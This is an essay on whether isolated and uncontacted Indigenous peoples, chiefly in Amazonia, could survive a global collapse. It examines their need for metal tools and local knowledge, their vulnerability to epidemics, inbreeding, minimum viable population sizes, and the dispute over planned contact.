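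Isolated people want steel tools. Bina Matis, whose people in Brazil were once uncontacted, remembered a plane dropping machetes and axes on their village. Officials later hung up knives and pans to draw them out. Walker and colleagues report that everyone they interviewed had stayed isolated mainly out of fear, and that people wanted to trade, above all for machetes and axes. They could only interview people who had made contact, and those people may have wanted goods more than those who stayed away. Wamaxuá Awá, who left the forest in 2009, told Survival International that he would advise uncontacted Awá to stay there because the outside had nothing for them.

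Hunters and fishers would have to work longer without metal tools, but losing them would not be fatal. Metal is closer to a necessity for gardeners, at least for the first few years without it. Even so, the archaeological and historical record makes it very unlikely that losing metal would by itself destroy every group.

### Knowledge and land

People can starve in places where others with worse equipment live well. Rodriguez summarises several cases from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, fit and well supplied, became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. Members of the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia and the Narváez expedition in Florida died in places with much more food than the Arctic.

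Knowledge of this kind takes generations to build up, and it is the strongest reason to expect isolated peoples to cope without the industrial world. Other people have it too. Rodriguez thinks there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers, most of whom already know how to grow their own food. She expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and supplies they need after a collapse, which would leave far more skilled survivors than there are uncontacted people.

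The explorers' deaths also show how local such knowledge is. An Inuit hunter's skills would be of little use on North Sentinel Island. Even within Amazonia, a person cut off from home and company struggles. Karapiru Awá escaped a massacre in about 1977 and spent the next ten years alone, walking more than 400 miles through the forest. He survived, but he was often hungry and had no medicine for the gunshot wound in his back.

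Isolated peoples need each other to share work and food, other groups to find spouses in, and healthy adults to hunt and plant. Above all, they need their land. During the gold rush on Yanomami territory under President Bolsonaro, miners polluted the rivers with mercury and brought malaria. Illness and fear of attack kept people from hunting, fishing and tending their gardens, and many families became severely malnourished, even though they still lived among hundreds of plants they knew how to use.

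## Does isolation protect them from disease or make them more vulnerable?

Isolation makes an infection less likely to reach a group but more destructive if it does. A group of a few hundred people is too small to keep most epidemic diseases in circulation, so it is usually free of them and hardly anyone in it is immune.

### Why immunity lapses

People who survive measles are normally immune for life, so the virus can persist in a place only if births supply new hosts fast enough. Epidemiologists call the population below which an infection dies out locally, until somebody brings it in again, the critical community size. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales and described three patterns, which Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*,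 summarise as follows:

- In cities of more than 250,000 people, measles never went away. There were always a few cases, and now and then a larger outbreak.
- In towns of about 10,000 to 250,000, epidemics came at regular intervals, with no cases in between.
- In smaller places, measles appeared only when someone brought it in. It spread quickly, ran out of people to infect and disappeared.

Francis Black, an epidemiologist who worked with newly contacted Amazonian peoples, later found a similar relationship in 19 island populations, though crowding and links with the outside world also made a difference.

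Every uncontacted people is small enough to fall well within the third pattern, even the Mashco Piro, who number about 750. The world's uncontacted people total roughly 10,000, which would only just reach the second pattern even if they all lived in one town.

Once measles has gone from a population, immunity disappears as the survivors die and children grow up without meeting the virus. The next outbreak is then a virgin-soil epidemic, one in a population where almost nobody has immunity from earlier exposure. A population can become this vulnerable again well within a lifetime. The Hitnü, hunter-gatherers from Arauca in Colombia, had a measles epidemic in 1964 and no further cases by 1982. *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)* (Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the ages of the population in 1981 from an anthropologist's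 notebooks. People under 20 far outnumbered their elders, and nearly all of them had been born since the epidemic. Unless they had been vaccinated, most of the Hitnü were susceptible again after only 17 years.

### An epidemic in a group of 150

A short equation gives the share of a population that an epidemic will infect. Let R0 be the number of people whom one sick person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. Let z be the share of the group that eventually falls ill. In a group of N people, zN fall ill and each makes R0 infectious contacts, which comes to R0·z contacts for every member of the group. If the contacts fall at random, the chance that a given person receives none is exp(−R0·z). The people who receive none are the ones who escape, so

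z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

With R0 = 3, the solution is z = 0.94, so about 141 people in a group of 150 fall ill. If the disease kills 20% of them, about 28 die.

| R0 | Share who fall ill | Ill in a group of 150 | Deaths at 20% fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 87 | 17 |
| 2 | 80% | 120 | 24 |
| 3 | 94% | 141 | 28 |
| 15 | almost 100% | 150 | 30 |

An R0 of 1.5 to 2 is typical of pandemic influenza, and 15 is typical of measles.

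The equation doesn't depend on the size of the group, so a city without immunity would lose the same share of its people. But most adults in a city have had the common infections or been vaccinated against them. If half of the 150 were immune, a disease with R0 = 3 would infect about 44 people and kill about 9. If more than two-thirds were immune, each case would infect fewer than one other person on average and the outbreak would soon stop.

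Real groups don't mix at random, since families may live in separate camps or walk away from the sick. An infected visitor may also recover before infecting anyone. In the simplest version of the model, a single case with R0 = 3 has about a one-in-three chance of not starting an epidemic. The equation describes what happens when the infection takes hold and people stay together.

The Hitnü had stopped living apart shortly before measles reached them. Around 1962 a rancher persuaded about 300 of them to leave their scattered forest settlements for a village beside his ranch. Two years later measles killed at least 100. *History of the measles epidemics in Colombia* reports that a third of the people died within days, most of them children and older adults. The survivors burned the village and returned to the forest.

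### When nobody can fetch water

Far fewer than 20% of well-fed patients with nursing care die of measles or seasonal influenza. Epidemics in populations never before exposed to a disease kill more, partly because adults and children are ill in the same week, and a feverish person with no one to bring water can die of thirst even near a river. *Book Review Forum* (Black 1990), a discussion of population losses in Hawaii, describes how nobody remains well enough to carry water or tend the fires, and people lie down and wait to die.

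If the 20% covers only deaths from the disease itself, the calculation for 150 people leaves out deaths from hunger, thirst and neglect. If those causes killed a tenth of the 122 people still alive, 12 more would die, bringing total deaths to 40, or 27% of the group.

Some deaths from an epidemic come after the infection has passed. Alex Tinyú was a child when settlers and missionaries entered the territory of his people, the Nukak of Colombia, in the late 1980s. He told Survival International that influenza left children without parents or grandparents. Some of the children starved, jaguars killed others, and some fell into rivers.

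### The Nahua in 1984

An unusually detailed record of such an epidemic concerns the Nahua, or Yora, of south-eastern Peru. In *Dilemas que se presentan en los primeros contactos con un grupo étnico*, Dagget (1991) describes it from the perspective of the Summer Institute of Linguistics, the missionary organisation that sent doctors and nurses. The account may therefore favour the institute, but it gives dates and numbers for most of what happened.

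In April 1984, loggers at the edge of Nahua territory met three men and took them downriver to a town, where they received clothes, axes and machetes. Two of them returned to the town in June with two other men. Many townspeople had colds, and the visitors began to cough. A doctor prescribed antibiotics and advised them to spend at least ten days hunting on the way back so that they would not infect their relatives, but they went straight home.

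By the end of July, the missionaries had heard of four deaths. Their medical team reached the worst-affected settlement on 5 August and found up to 25 people, some unconscious and others too weak to look for food or collect firewood. The team diagnosed pneumonia, complicated by parasites and malaria. More people arrived over the following days, and the team treated 180 to 200 patients, 130 of them gravely ill. According to Dagget, the original contact had involved about 200 people, so nearly everyone was sick, much as the equation predicts.

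Some patients died despite intensive care, and up to 25 people whom the team could not reach reportedly died too. The mission's planes made eleven flights with medicine, supplies and staff to relieve each team, which was exhausted after a few days. Food was a problem for months because people were too ill to harvest their gardens, and only one man could eat the beans that the mission offered.

The deaths continued after this first epidemic. Walker and colleagues (2015), whose co-author, the anthropologist Kim Hill, was in the region during the 1980s, write that missionaries gave the Yora excellent care for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of people died within a few weeks. ABC News (2020), citing the anthropologist Beatriz Huertas, reports that influenza and whooping cough killed more than half of the Nahua in the years after contact. The campaign group Amazon Watch puts the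 loss at almost half. Shocorua, a Yora woman, recalled in Survival International's *Loggers poised to overrun uncontacted Indians* (2001) that "my uncle and cousins died as they were walking along".

### The record of 117 epidemics

To find out how typical such losses were, Walker and colleagues searched ethnographies and Brazilian records for epidemics in Greater Amazonia. They found 117 between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies. For each epidemic, they calculated the share of the population that died per year.

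Mean mortality was 25% and the median was 18%, with a range from 0.2% to 97%. In a typical case, 32 people died in a society of 180. Measles accounted for 37% of the disease records, influenza for 25% and malaria for 13%. Average mortality was similar for all three, at 24%, 28% and 27%.

Later epidemics killed a smaller share of people than earlier ones, and so did epidemics that came longer after a society's first sustained peaceful contact. On the best-fitting curve, mortality is 26% at contact and halves about every 19 years, reaching roughly 1% after a century. A model that includes both trends estimates mortality at 24% for a society contacted in 1963 and predicts 10% for one contacted in 2015. Each trend alone explains only about a fifth of the variation, so neither is much use for predicting what would happen to a particular group.

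The data include only four epidemics since 2000, each killing less than 5% of the population. Two were outbreaks of hepatitis, probably type A, which rarely kills. Walker and colleagues doubt that poor reporting explains the small number, because recent outbreaks should be easier to document than old ones. They suggest that visitors are now more likely to be vaccinated and that more villages have some health care. This is encouraging, but four epidemics, half of them from a mild disease, are too few to establish that contact has become safe.

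The averages may also leave out the worst epidemics, because one that killed everyone, or everyone who could have described it to an outsider, is unlikely to appear in an ethnography. Walker and colleagues excluded missionary contacts with the Zuruahã, the Zo'é and the Ayoreo because the contacts were too poorly documented, although all three led to many deaths.

### Why another figure is above 80%

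According to Survival's summary of its 2025 survey, disease typically kills more than 80% of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. This is not necessarily incompatible with an average of 25%, because the two figures measure different things.

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) is Survival's source. It used censuses of Brazilian peoples and found that three out of four populations with a recorded decline around contact fell by more than 80%. This is the cumulative loss from all causes, including violence and disease. The main chapter of Survival's survey correctly reports it as a loss of population, but the summary attributes it all to disease. Populations reached their lowest point an average of 8.6 years after contact.

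Annual losses as large as those Walker and colleagues found would add up to such a collapse if they continued. The Nambikwara of Brazil lost 90% of their population between 1948 and 1956, according to *The Articulation of the Indigenous Peoples of Brazil* (da Silva, Nascimento and colleagues, 2021). That is equivalent to losing 25% of those remaining each year. The Panará lost 82% between 1967 and 1975, equivalent to about 20% a year.

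The average gap between epidemics in the 117 records is seven years, so a people might have two in its first decade of contact. Two epidemics that each killed 25% would reduce the population by 44%. Hamilton and colleagues found an average fall of 43% in the 24 populations with a census at contact and another within 20 years. The close match is partly luck, but it suggests much of the 80% decline happened before peaceful contact. Where earlier estimates exist, populations had been 5.5 times larger some decades before, when outsiders were already bringing infections and attacking villages.

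Several peoples of the Andaman Islands suffered similar losses and did not recover. The Great Andamanese numbered almost 7,000 when Britain colonised the islands in the 1850s. Measles, influenza, syphilis and violence killed more than 99% of them, and only about 50 remain. On neighbouring islands, the Onge lost 85% of their population and the Jangil died out. The Sentinelese, also in the Andamans, kept nearly everyone off their island and still live there. For human survival, the colony counts as a common cause because it brought the same infections and violence to several isolated peoples within a few decades.

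### Genes and circumstances

Researchers disagree about why these epidemics killed so many people. Genetic explanations focus on the low genetic variety of Amazonian peoples. As small groups split off and moved south through the Americas, each carried only some of the gene variants of the population it left. The genes thought most likely to matter are the HLA genes, which help the immune system recognise infected cells.

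Black counts 20 to 30 variants at each of three important HLA sites in large, mixed populations, compared with four or five in South American and Polynesian peoples. Everyone has two genes at each site, so 25 variants per site allow 25⁶, or about 244 million, combinations, while five allow fewer than 16,000. Children in less varied populations often inherit the same set from both parents, and so have only half the usual number of HLA antigens. Black reports that these children survive less well, but is not certain that infection is the reason. Black thinks the problem is that "there are just too few different genes", not that the genes themselves are inferior.

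Another genetic hypothesis is that small, scattered populations never had the crowd diseases of the Old World, so natural selection did not favour resistance to them. Walker and colleagues find little direct support for either idea. Many native Amazonians produce normal immune responses to measles and to vaccines, and nobody has shown how particular genes would cause the high death rates. The best evidence they cite is a link between tuberculosis and gene variants that are common among the Aché of Paraguay.

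Environmental explanations focus on the lack of childhood exposure and on conditions around the time of contact. People go hungry, flee, fight or crowd into missions, and they catch several infections at once. Black reports that when a cold virus spread among the Tirió during a measles vaccination campaign, their fevers were much more dangerous than those the vaccine caused alone.

The 2022 review *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes the same disagreement across the Americas. One explanation is an "innate susceptibility" to imported pathogens, and the other is a combination of disease, war, killings, falling birth rates and poor sanitation. Old accounts are poor evidence for deciding between them because their writers identified diseases by symptoms.

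The fall in mortality during the twentieth century is better evidence, and it suggests that circumstances mattered more than genetic resistance. Survivors of an epidemic may be genetically more resistant than those who died, which might partly explain why later epidemics in the same society were milder. But this selection cannot explain why peoples first contacted in 1980 did better than those first contacted in 1950, because neither group had been through it. Treatment also made an immediate difference. Missionaries and anthropologists gave antibiotics and food to a band of 25 Aché after contact in 1978, and one person died. In another Aché community of 35, where a missionary family has provided continuous care since 1979, contact caused no deaths.

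In a global catastrophe, a pandemic that reached an isolated people through a neighbouring village would not necessarily bring gunmen, ranchers or forced resettlement, but it would also arrive without antibiotics or anyone to carry water for the sick. Amazonian peoples share much of their limited variety in HLA immune genes, so an infection that was unusually dangerous to one group for genetic reasons would probably be dangerous to many.

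### How an infection could reach them

Remoteness makes a pandemic less likely to arrive, as Beckstead argues, but an infection can reach an uncontacted people without anyone from a city meeting them. Walker and colleagues describe how it can pass from a village that trades with towns to one that trades less, and finally to the isolated group. That last contact may be friendly; some Yine villages, for example, grow food for the Mashco Piro.

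Outsiders who enter the forest reduce the number of people an infection must pass through to reach an isolated group. According to Survival International, logging directly threatens nearly 65% of uncontacted groups, mining more than 40%, and drug gangs more than 30%. Missionaries are trying to reach more than one in six. These percentages don't measure actual contact, since a logger may work in a territory for months without meeting its inhabitants, but each expedition adds to their risk of infection.

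Even outsiders with no plan to exploit the land have carried diseases to isolated peoples. In 1969 a journalist with influenza joined a Brazilian government expedition to the Tapayuna. FUNAI had estimated their number at 1,220 in 1960, and about 40 were left two decades later. An article from the Pulitzer Center reports that at least four Matsigenka people in Peru died in a 2007 epidemic that an anthropologist linked to a visiting film crew.

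Sick people have also carried infections deeper into the forest. Bina Matis, whose people fell ill at a Brazilian government camp, remembered that everyone rushed back to the forest, where many died of pneumonia. In a global pandemic, survivors from river towns might go upstream looking for food or safety. But loggers, miners and traffickers need fuel, wages and buyers, and most would have no reason to come or stay once those were gone.

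Some infections can reach isolated people without any face-to-face contact. Black writes that polio, and possibly hepatitis A, reached the Xikrin of Brazil through contaminated water while they were still at war with their neighbours. Mosquitoes can carry malaria to a group from an infected person within their range. Yellow fever circulates among forest monkeys and the mosquitoes that bite them, so it can persist where there are far too few people to sustain it. A new pandemic disease that established itself in wild animals could do the same and return after the human outbreak had ended, so avoiding strangers would be little protection against it.

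Past epidemics usually stayed within one society. Walker and colleagues found only three outbreaks that clearly spread from one society to another: influenza in 1948 and measles in 1954 and 1965, all among ten societies in Brazil's Upper Xingu. The data appear to list each society's losses separately, so these three outbreaks could account for many more than three of the 117 records. The Upper Xingu was unusual because officials had contacted many peoples there in a short time and moved some of them closer together. It was also unusually well studied, so similar outbreaks elsewhere may have gone unrecorded. Walker and colleagues add that some infections may have taken more than a year to spread, which would make one epidemic look like several.

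Still, the pattern supports the idea that what happens to one isolated group need not happen to the others. When small populations live some distance apart, an infection tends to run out of people to infect in one before it can reach the next. A pandemic would test this barrier much more severely than the local outbreaks in the data did, because it could approach hundreds of groups at once, through whichever neighbours or intruders each of them had.

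### What happened with COVID-19

COVID-19 reached the outer links of these chains. Brazil recorded its first Indigenous case within about three weeks of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 7 September, 30,218 Indigenous people from 156 peoples had caught the virus and 786 had died, according to figures from Brazil's national Indigenous organisation that da Silva and colleagues reproduce. *Epidemiological Analysis of COVID-19 Cases in Native Amazonian Communities from Peru* describes how the virus reached native communities there during the first wave despite early controls.

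Remote villages in Ecuador had little protection either. *COVID-19 outbreaks among isolated Amazonian indigenous people, Ecuador* (Henriquez-Trujillo, Ortiz-Prado et al., 2021) describes visits to 14 communities between June and September 2020, many of them accessible only by boat or plane. Twelve already had outbreaks. Of the 769 people tested, 378 (49%) were infected, and the share ranged from 30% to 90% in the affected communities. The researchers recorded no deaths during their visits, though community leaders suspected that the virus had caused some.

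These people had contact with outsiders. The nearest uncontacted peoples, the Tagaeri and Taromenane, have some contact with the Waorani. Almost half of the Waorani whom the team tested were infected, so a single meeting could have passed the virus to either group. Nobody could test the Tagaeri or Taromenane. An outbreak with few deaths in an uncontacted group would probably have gone unnoticed, so the lack of a confirmed one is weak evidence that the virus never reached them.

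Death rates from COVID-19 among contacted peoples were much lower than in the old contact epidemics. The largest Brazilian study in the review *Seroprevalence and lethality by SARS-CoV-2 in indigenous populations of Latin America* counted 549 deaths among 41,855 Indigenous cases, or 1.3%. In Condorcanqui, a hard-hit area in the north of Peru's Amazonas region, the death rate was 0.95%, well below the national average, and native Amazonian patients in the region were less likely to die than others. Mexican studies found rates of 16% to 20%, but these rates depend heavily on whether health workers test everybody or only the very sick. *Cases and deaths from severe acute respiratory syndrome caused by COVID-19* (Martins, Penna and colleagues, 2026) found that the rate of severe cases was more than 17 times higher in the worst-affected of Brazil's Indigenous health districts than in the least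 affected.

Karapiru Awá, who had survived ten years alone in the forest, died of COVID-19 in July 2021, aged 75.

Unlike measles, COVID-19 was new to everyone in 2020, so the Waorani had no less immunity from earlier infection than people in São Paulo did. Isolated peoples are especially vulnerable mainly to old diseases, which other people catch in childhood or are vaccinated against. Isolation would put them at little disadvantage against a new pathogen, and it might protect them greatly if the pathogen never reached them. But the people who brought it could also bring influenza, measles and whooping cough, and a group might then face several infections at once, as the Nahua did.

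### Fast diseases and slow ones

How long a disease circulates near an isolated people may matter as much as how deadly it is. Black illustrates this with Captain Cook's 74-week voyage from England to Hawaii. Influenza lasts at most a week in one person and would have spread through the crew of a cramped ship in no more than three such cycles, so it could not have survived even the six-week leg from Tahiti. Tuberculosis, syphilis and gonorrhoea could have, because people carry them for months or years and can still travel.

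A disease that makes people too ill to travel within days, or frightens them into staying at home, could die out in the towns before anyone carried it into the remotest forest. An infection that people carry without knowing it leaves more time for a chance meeting with an isolated group. Suppose a group meets outsiders twice a year, and one meeting in ten would pass on whatever is circulating among them. The chance that a disease reaches the group is about 4% if it passes through the region in ten weeks, and 63% if it circulates for five years. Among 196 such groups, the fast disease would reach about seven and the slow one about 124.

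Real groups differ much more than this. The Sentinelese may go years without meeting outsiders, and surf makes their reef impassable for more than half the year. The Mashco Piro come to the riverbanks in the dry season, so a fast epidemic during the rains might miss them. The most exposed groups would catch almost any disease that reached their neighbours.

Delay does not guarantee escape, however. According to *Health and demography of native Amazonians*, which cites the archaeologist Betty Meggers, a smallpox epidemic was in the lower Amazon in 1621 and reached the upper Amazon in 1651. The later outbreak may have been a separate introduction, but if it was the same epidemic, smallpox crossed the basin in 30 years without engines or roads.

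### An epidemic without doctors

Today a medical team can respond to an outbreak in a newly contacted group, though not always in time. Walker and colleagues believe that a team which stays for years, treats people around the clock and supplies food can reduce deaths almost to zero. Survival International is much more pessimistic, citing Brazil's contact with the Arara in 1981, when people died despite doctors, nurses, medicines and a helicopter. This disagreement matters for whether governments should ever plan a contact, but it matters less here because there would be no team to send after a pandemic had killed nearly everyone else.

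The prediction of 10% mortality for a contact in 2015 would no longer apply, because it reflects medicine and vaccination that would be unavailable. For a familiar disease, the older average of about 25% is a more reasonable starting point, though it may be too low because some of the societies it was calculated from had help from missionaries or nurses. Mortality from a new disease could be almost anything. An infection as mild as COVID-19 would leave nearly every group intact. One with an R0 of 3 that killed half of those it infected would kill about 70 people in a group of 150, not counting deaths from hunger and neglect.

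Single epidemics rarely kill an entire people, but they have destroyed whole communities. Survival International reports that measles wiped out an isolated Yanomami community in Brazil sometime between 1967 and 1975, after a highway crossed its land. Smaller groups are in more danger because the same death rate leaves them with fewer hunters and parents.

The danger from the old diseases would eventually decline, because the critical community size applies to other survivors too. In Rodriguez's worst case, about 800,000 people remain alive worldwide. If they lived in groups of a few thousand with little travel between them, no group would be large enough to sustain measles, and the virus would probably die out. Influenza would become much rarer among people, although wild birds would still carry it. Slower infections could remain, since tuberculosis can lie dormant for decades, and chickenpox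 can return in old age as shingles and infect a child who has never had chickenpox. For measles and influenza, isolated peoples would be most at risk in the first months or years, while the outside population was still large enough to sustain these diseases and people were fleeing the towns.

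## Are the groups large enough and secure enough to last?

A group that escapes every epidemic can still die out through ordinary bad luck. Drownings, snakebites and stillbirths average out from year to year among thousands of people but not among twenty, where one bad decade can leave too few adults to hunt or no couple able to have children.

### What kills a small population

The sex of children is the simplest example of how chance can harm a small group. If ten children in a group grow up, there is a 17% chance that three or fewer of them are girls. Among a hundred children, the chance of an equally severe shortage (30 girls or fewer) is about 1 in 25,000. In the small group, such a shortage would cut the next generation's births by 40% or more, making that generation smaller still and more exposed to chance.

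The Piripkura of Brazil may already be too few to last in the forest. Rita Piripkura told Survival International that about 15 of her relatives were still there when she left. Outsiders now know of only two, her brother and her nephew. If there are no others, the group cannot continue in the forest, however well the two men live, because they cannot have children.

A group can also run out of people who are allowed to marry each other. Recently contacted people have described rules that forbid marriage within a band or family group, so each band has to find spouses in another. Villages or bands that exchange spouses, goods and knowledge form a metapopulation. If loggers or a new road separate the bands, one of them may have plenty of young adults but no permitted couples. That band could relax its rules, but its members would then be marrying close relatives.

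### Inbreeding

Most people carry a few harmful gene variants that do damage only when a person inherits two copies. Related parents are more likely to both pass on the same variant. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient F, the chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in a shared ancestor. F is about 0.06 for the child of first cousins and 0.25 for the child of a brother and sister.

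In a closed population, F rises even if everyone avoids close relatives, because eventually everyone is related. Let Ne be the effective population size, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. Such a population has 2Ne copies of each gene, so two copies drawn at random have a chance of 1/(2Ne) of coming from the same copy in the previous generation. The chance that they don't is 1 − 1/(2Ne). Over t generations these chances multiply, which gives

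F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

Ne is usually well below the head count, because children and old people don't reproduce and some adults have many more children than others. An unequal sex ratio lowers it too. With m men and f women, Ne is 4mf/(m + f), so a group of 5 men and 20 women has an Ne of 16. If Ne is between a third and a half of the head count, a common range for humans, an Ne of 50 means a group of about 100 to 150.

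| Effective size (Ne) | F after 10 generations (about 280 years) | F after 40 generations (about 1,100 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 25 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In a group with an effective population size (Ne) of 50, the average person is more inbred than the child of first cousins after ten generations (an inbreeding coefficient, F, of about 0.10) and more inbred than the child of a brother and sister after forty (F of about 0.33). If a harmful variant makes up 1% of the copies of a gene, about 1 person in 10,000 has two copies in a large population. In the small group, this rises to about 1 in 950 after ten generations and about 1 in 300 after forty.

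The geneticist Alan Bittles and a colleague estimated in 2010 that about 3.5 more children in every hundred die before adulthood when their parents are first cousins. If deaths rise in proportion to the inbreeding coefficient, a group with an effective population size of 50 would lose about five extra children per hundred after ten generations and 19 after forty. These losses are heavy, but a population in which women have five or six children each might survive them.

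Growth would prevent most of this inbreeding. If the same group grew by 3% a year, it would more than double each generation, and F would never rise much above 0.02. Marriage with other groups also helps. In the standard model, if the villages together have a large population, F within each village levels off near 1/(4m + 1), where m is now the number of incomers per generation who have children there. One incomer per generation holds F at about 0.2, and two hold it at about 0.11.

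Many uncontacted people probably descend from survivors of the population collapse that followed Europeans' arrival in South America. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* (Castro e Silva, Ferraz and colleagues, 2021) used genomes from 58 Indigenous populations to estimate how their effective sizes had changed. Over the last 20 generations, roughly the period since Europeans arrived, these sizes fell by an average of 90%, and by almost 99% among speakers of Tupi languages, a family widespread in Amazonia.

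### What the Brazilian censuses show

A minimum viable population figure means little unless it specifies the chance of survival over a given period. Hamilton and colleagues tried to estimate the minimum viable population for Amazonia from censuses of Brazil's 238 contacted Indigenous societies. They could identify the lowest count at or after contact for 128 of these societies. The median of those lowest counts was 108 people, with a range of 2 to 3,086.

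About 85% of the surviving populations then grew, most of them by 3% to 4% a year. At 3.5%, a population doubles in 20 years. The Arikapú, the Aruá and the Karipuna of Rondônia apparently recovered from fewer than ten people each. Some of this growth came from groups merging or taking in other people rather than from births. After an epidemic that kills mainly the very young and the old, an unusually high share of the survivors can have children, so the population can grow fast for a while.

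Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a minimum viable population in the Brazilian Amazon is on the order of 100. Their figure of 108 is a typical low point rather than a strict minimum, because half of the populations behind it fell lower and survived. Whether a group has 90 people or 120 doesn't settle whether it will last.

They also simulated populations of between 2 and 1,024 people, in which women had an average of 5.8 children. They raised the death rate for the first 20 years to match the effect of contact on real groups. They ran each combination of assumptions 1,000 times and counted a population as extinct if only one person was left. Within 100 years, 98% of the populations that started with two people died out, compared with about 0% of those that started with more than 500. Better survival and higher fertility mattered most for groups of around 15, because much smaller groups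 usually died out by chance whatever their birth and death rates.

Hamilton and colleagues left inbreeding out of their simulations. This has a limited effect over a century, which is under four generations. With an effective population size (Ne) of 50, the inbreeding coefficient (F) reaches only about 0.035 in that time. With an Ne of 10 it reaches 0.17, so the results are too optimistic for the smallest groups. They also provide little evidence on whether a closed group of 100 could last a thousand years.

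The censuses describe people after contact, when many could get medicine or marry outsiders. Hamilton and colleagues found no sign that groups closer to roads and towns recovered faster, but they warn that an effect of health care would be hard to detect in these data. The simulations include the deaths that follow contact, so in that respect they overstate the danger to a group that stays isolated.

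The most serious problem is that the data come from societies that survived. About three-quarters of the societies known in Brazil died out after Europeans colonised it in the sixteenth century. The Karipuna survived a fall to eight or nine members, but nobody knows how many other peoples fell that low and died out. Among the surviving societies, 20 populations still had fewer than 108 people at their latest census, and several were shrinking.

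### Other estimates and real cases

Estimates of a safe size vary widely, mostly because researchers consider different time spans and levels of risk. Walker and colleagues say that a contacted population has reasonable prospects if it stays above 30 to 50 people. Rodriguez gives a range of 100 to 1,000. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed an effective size of 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough variation to adapt over the long term. For humans, these could mean total populations of about 100 to 150 and 1,000 to 1,500. Lochran Traill and colleagues reviewed estimates for more than 200 species in 2007 and found a typical figure of about 4,000, but this is a poor guide here because most of those species breed, die and compete very differently from humans.

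Island histories give some evidence of how small, isolated groups fare. In 1790, mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and a group of Polynesians settled on Pitcairn, an uninhabited island in the South Pacific. By 1800, killings and illness had left one man, about ten women and some twenty children. The population then grew by about 3.3% a year, much like the Amazonian rebounds, and reached 193 by 1856. But an earlier Polynesian community on Pitcairn had died out or left, apparently after it lost touch with the larger islands that supplied it with goods and spouses.

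Larger populations have survived much longer isolation. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia around 10,000 years ago, and several thousand people were still living there when British colonists arrived. Castro e Silva and colleagues found that ancient people from San Nicolas Island, off California, were genetically very different from other Native Americans, probably because chance changes in gene frequencies build up quickly in a small, isolated population. This difference does not by itself mean that the islanders were unhealthy.

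The Sentinelese may be the best living example of a small group surviving in isolation, with perhaps 50 to 200 people who can marry only each other. Visitors have consistently seen pregnant women and many children. Nobody has studied their genes or knows how long their population has been this small, so they are good evidence that such a group can last for generations, but not that it can last a thousand years.

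By these standards, few uncontacted groups look safe. Only the Mashco Piro and the Hongana Manyawa are known to be near or above 500 people, and the simulated populations above that size almost never died out. Even these two live in separate bands, and outsiders don't know how often the bands intermarry. Perhaps two dozen groups have more than 100 people. The rest would probably have to grow or find spouses elsewhere to survive more than a century or so.

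### One growing group in eight

Walker and colleagues tracked gardens by satellite to find out whether isolated groups were growing, since nobody could hold a census. They assumed about nine people per hectare of village and garden.

The largest of the eight groups, in the Brazilian state of Acre, had about 50 hectares of clearings and was clearing more land each year. It had also split in two, as growing Amazonian villages often do. Satellite records support this growth, since 37 of the 44 fires detected on its land were in 2007 or later. The other seven groups had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares each, which suggests roughly 25 to 120 people per group. One was clearing slightly more land over time but remained among the smallest. The other six had no clear trend.

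Walker and colleagues classed all seven as critically endangered. They were most worried about three villages with no apparent links to others. One, a group of about 40, had been clearing less land since 2008. It moved from Peru to Brazil, probably to escape drug traffickers, and then made contact with outsiders in 2014. Another, a Yanomami village with gold miners nearby, moved to an unknown place in late 2014.

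The small size of these groups is more certain than their lack of growth. Fourteen years is half a generation. A village of 30 growing at a healthy 2% a year would add about ten people in that time and need about one more hectare. The satellite data typically missed around 14% of the cleared area, and a group can also respond to danger by gardening less and hunting more. A stable cleared area is therefore consistent with slow growth or slow decline. The sample is also small, at eight of the 188 groups in South America, and includes only gardeners.

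### The dispute over planned contact

Until the mid-1980s, most South American governments regarded contact as progress. So many people died after contact that in 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a no-contact policy, under which the state protects an isolated people's land and does not initiate contact. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador later adopted similar policies.

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, Walker and Hill (2015) argued that isolated populations were not viable in the long term and that governments should plan "controlled contact". In the satellite study the following year, Walker and colleagues made the proposal more specific. They recommended that the state leave a growing group alone and monitor it from a distance. If a group isn't growing, they recommended contact, provided the state can organise it well. If the state can't, or the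 people refuse, they recommended protecting the land better.

Walker and colleagues say a well-organised contact must include interpreters, immediate legal rights to the land, and lasting medical care and food. They argue that isolated people already meet loggers and traffickers with no doctor present, and that a small group might not survive the next such meeting. A planned contact would at least bring medicine. They add that a people's rights are easier to protect once others know who they are and what they want.

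Ten Indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru called this proposal "dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*, and said that isolated peoples could thrive if outsiders stayed off their land. One signatory, which represents the Aché of Paraguay, evidently opposed letting outsiders decide when contact happens, even though the Aché's own contact in the 1970s included some of the best medical outcomes on record.

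Peru's Indigenous federations called the idea of controlled contact "arrogant and irresponsible", according to *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, a reply by the land-rights organisation Forest Peoples Programme. The organisation agrees with Walker and Hill that the groups have little chance of surviving without much stronger protection. But it doubts that Peru would carry out contact carefully when it doesn't enforce its existing rules. The government had opened about a third of one reserve for isolated peoples to gas extraction, and companies that wanted the rest would have strong reason to favour contact.

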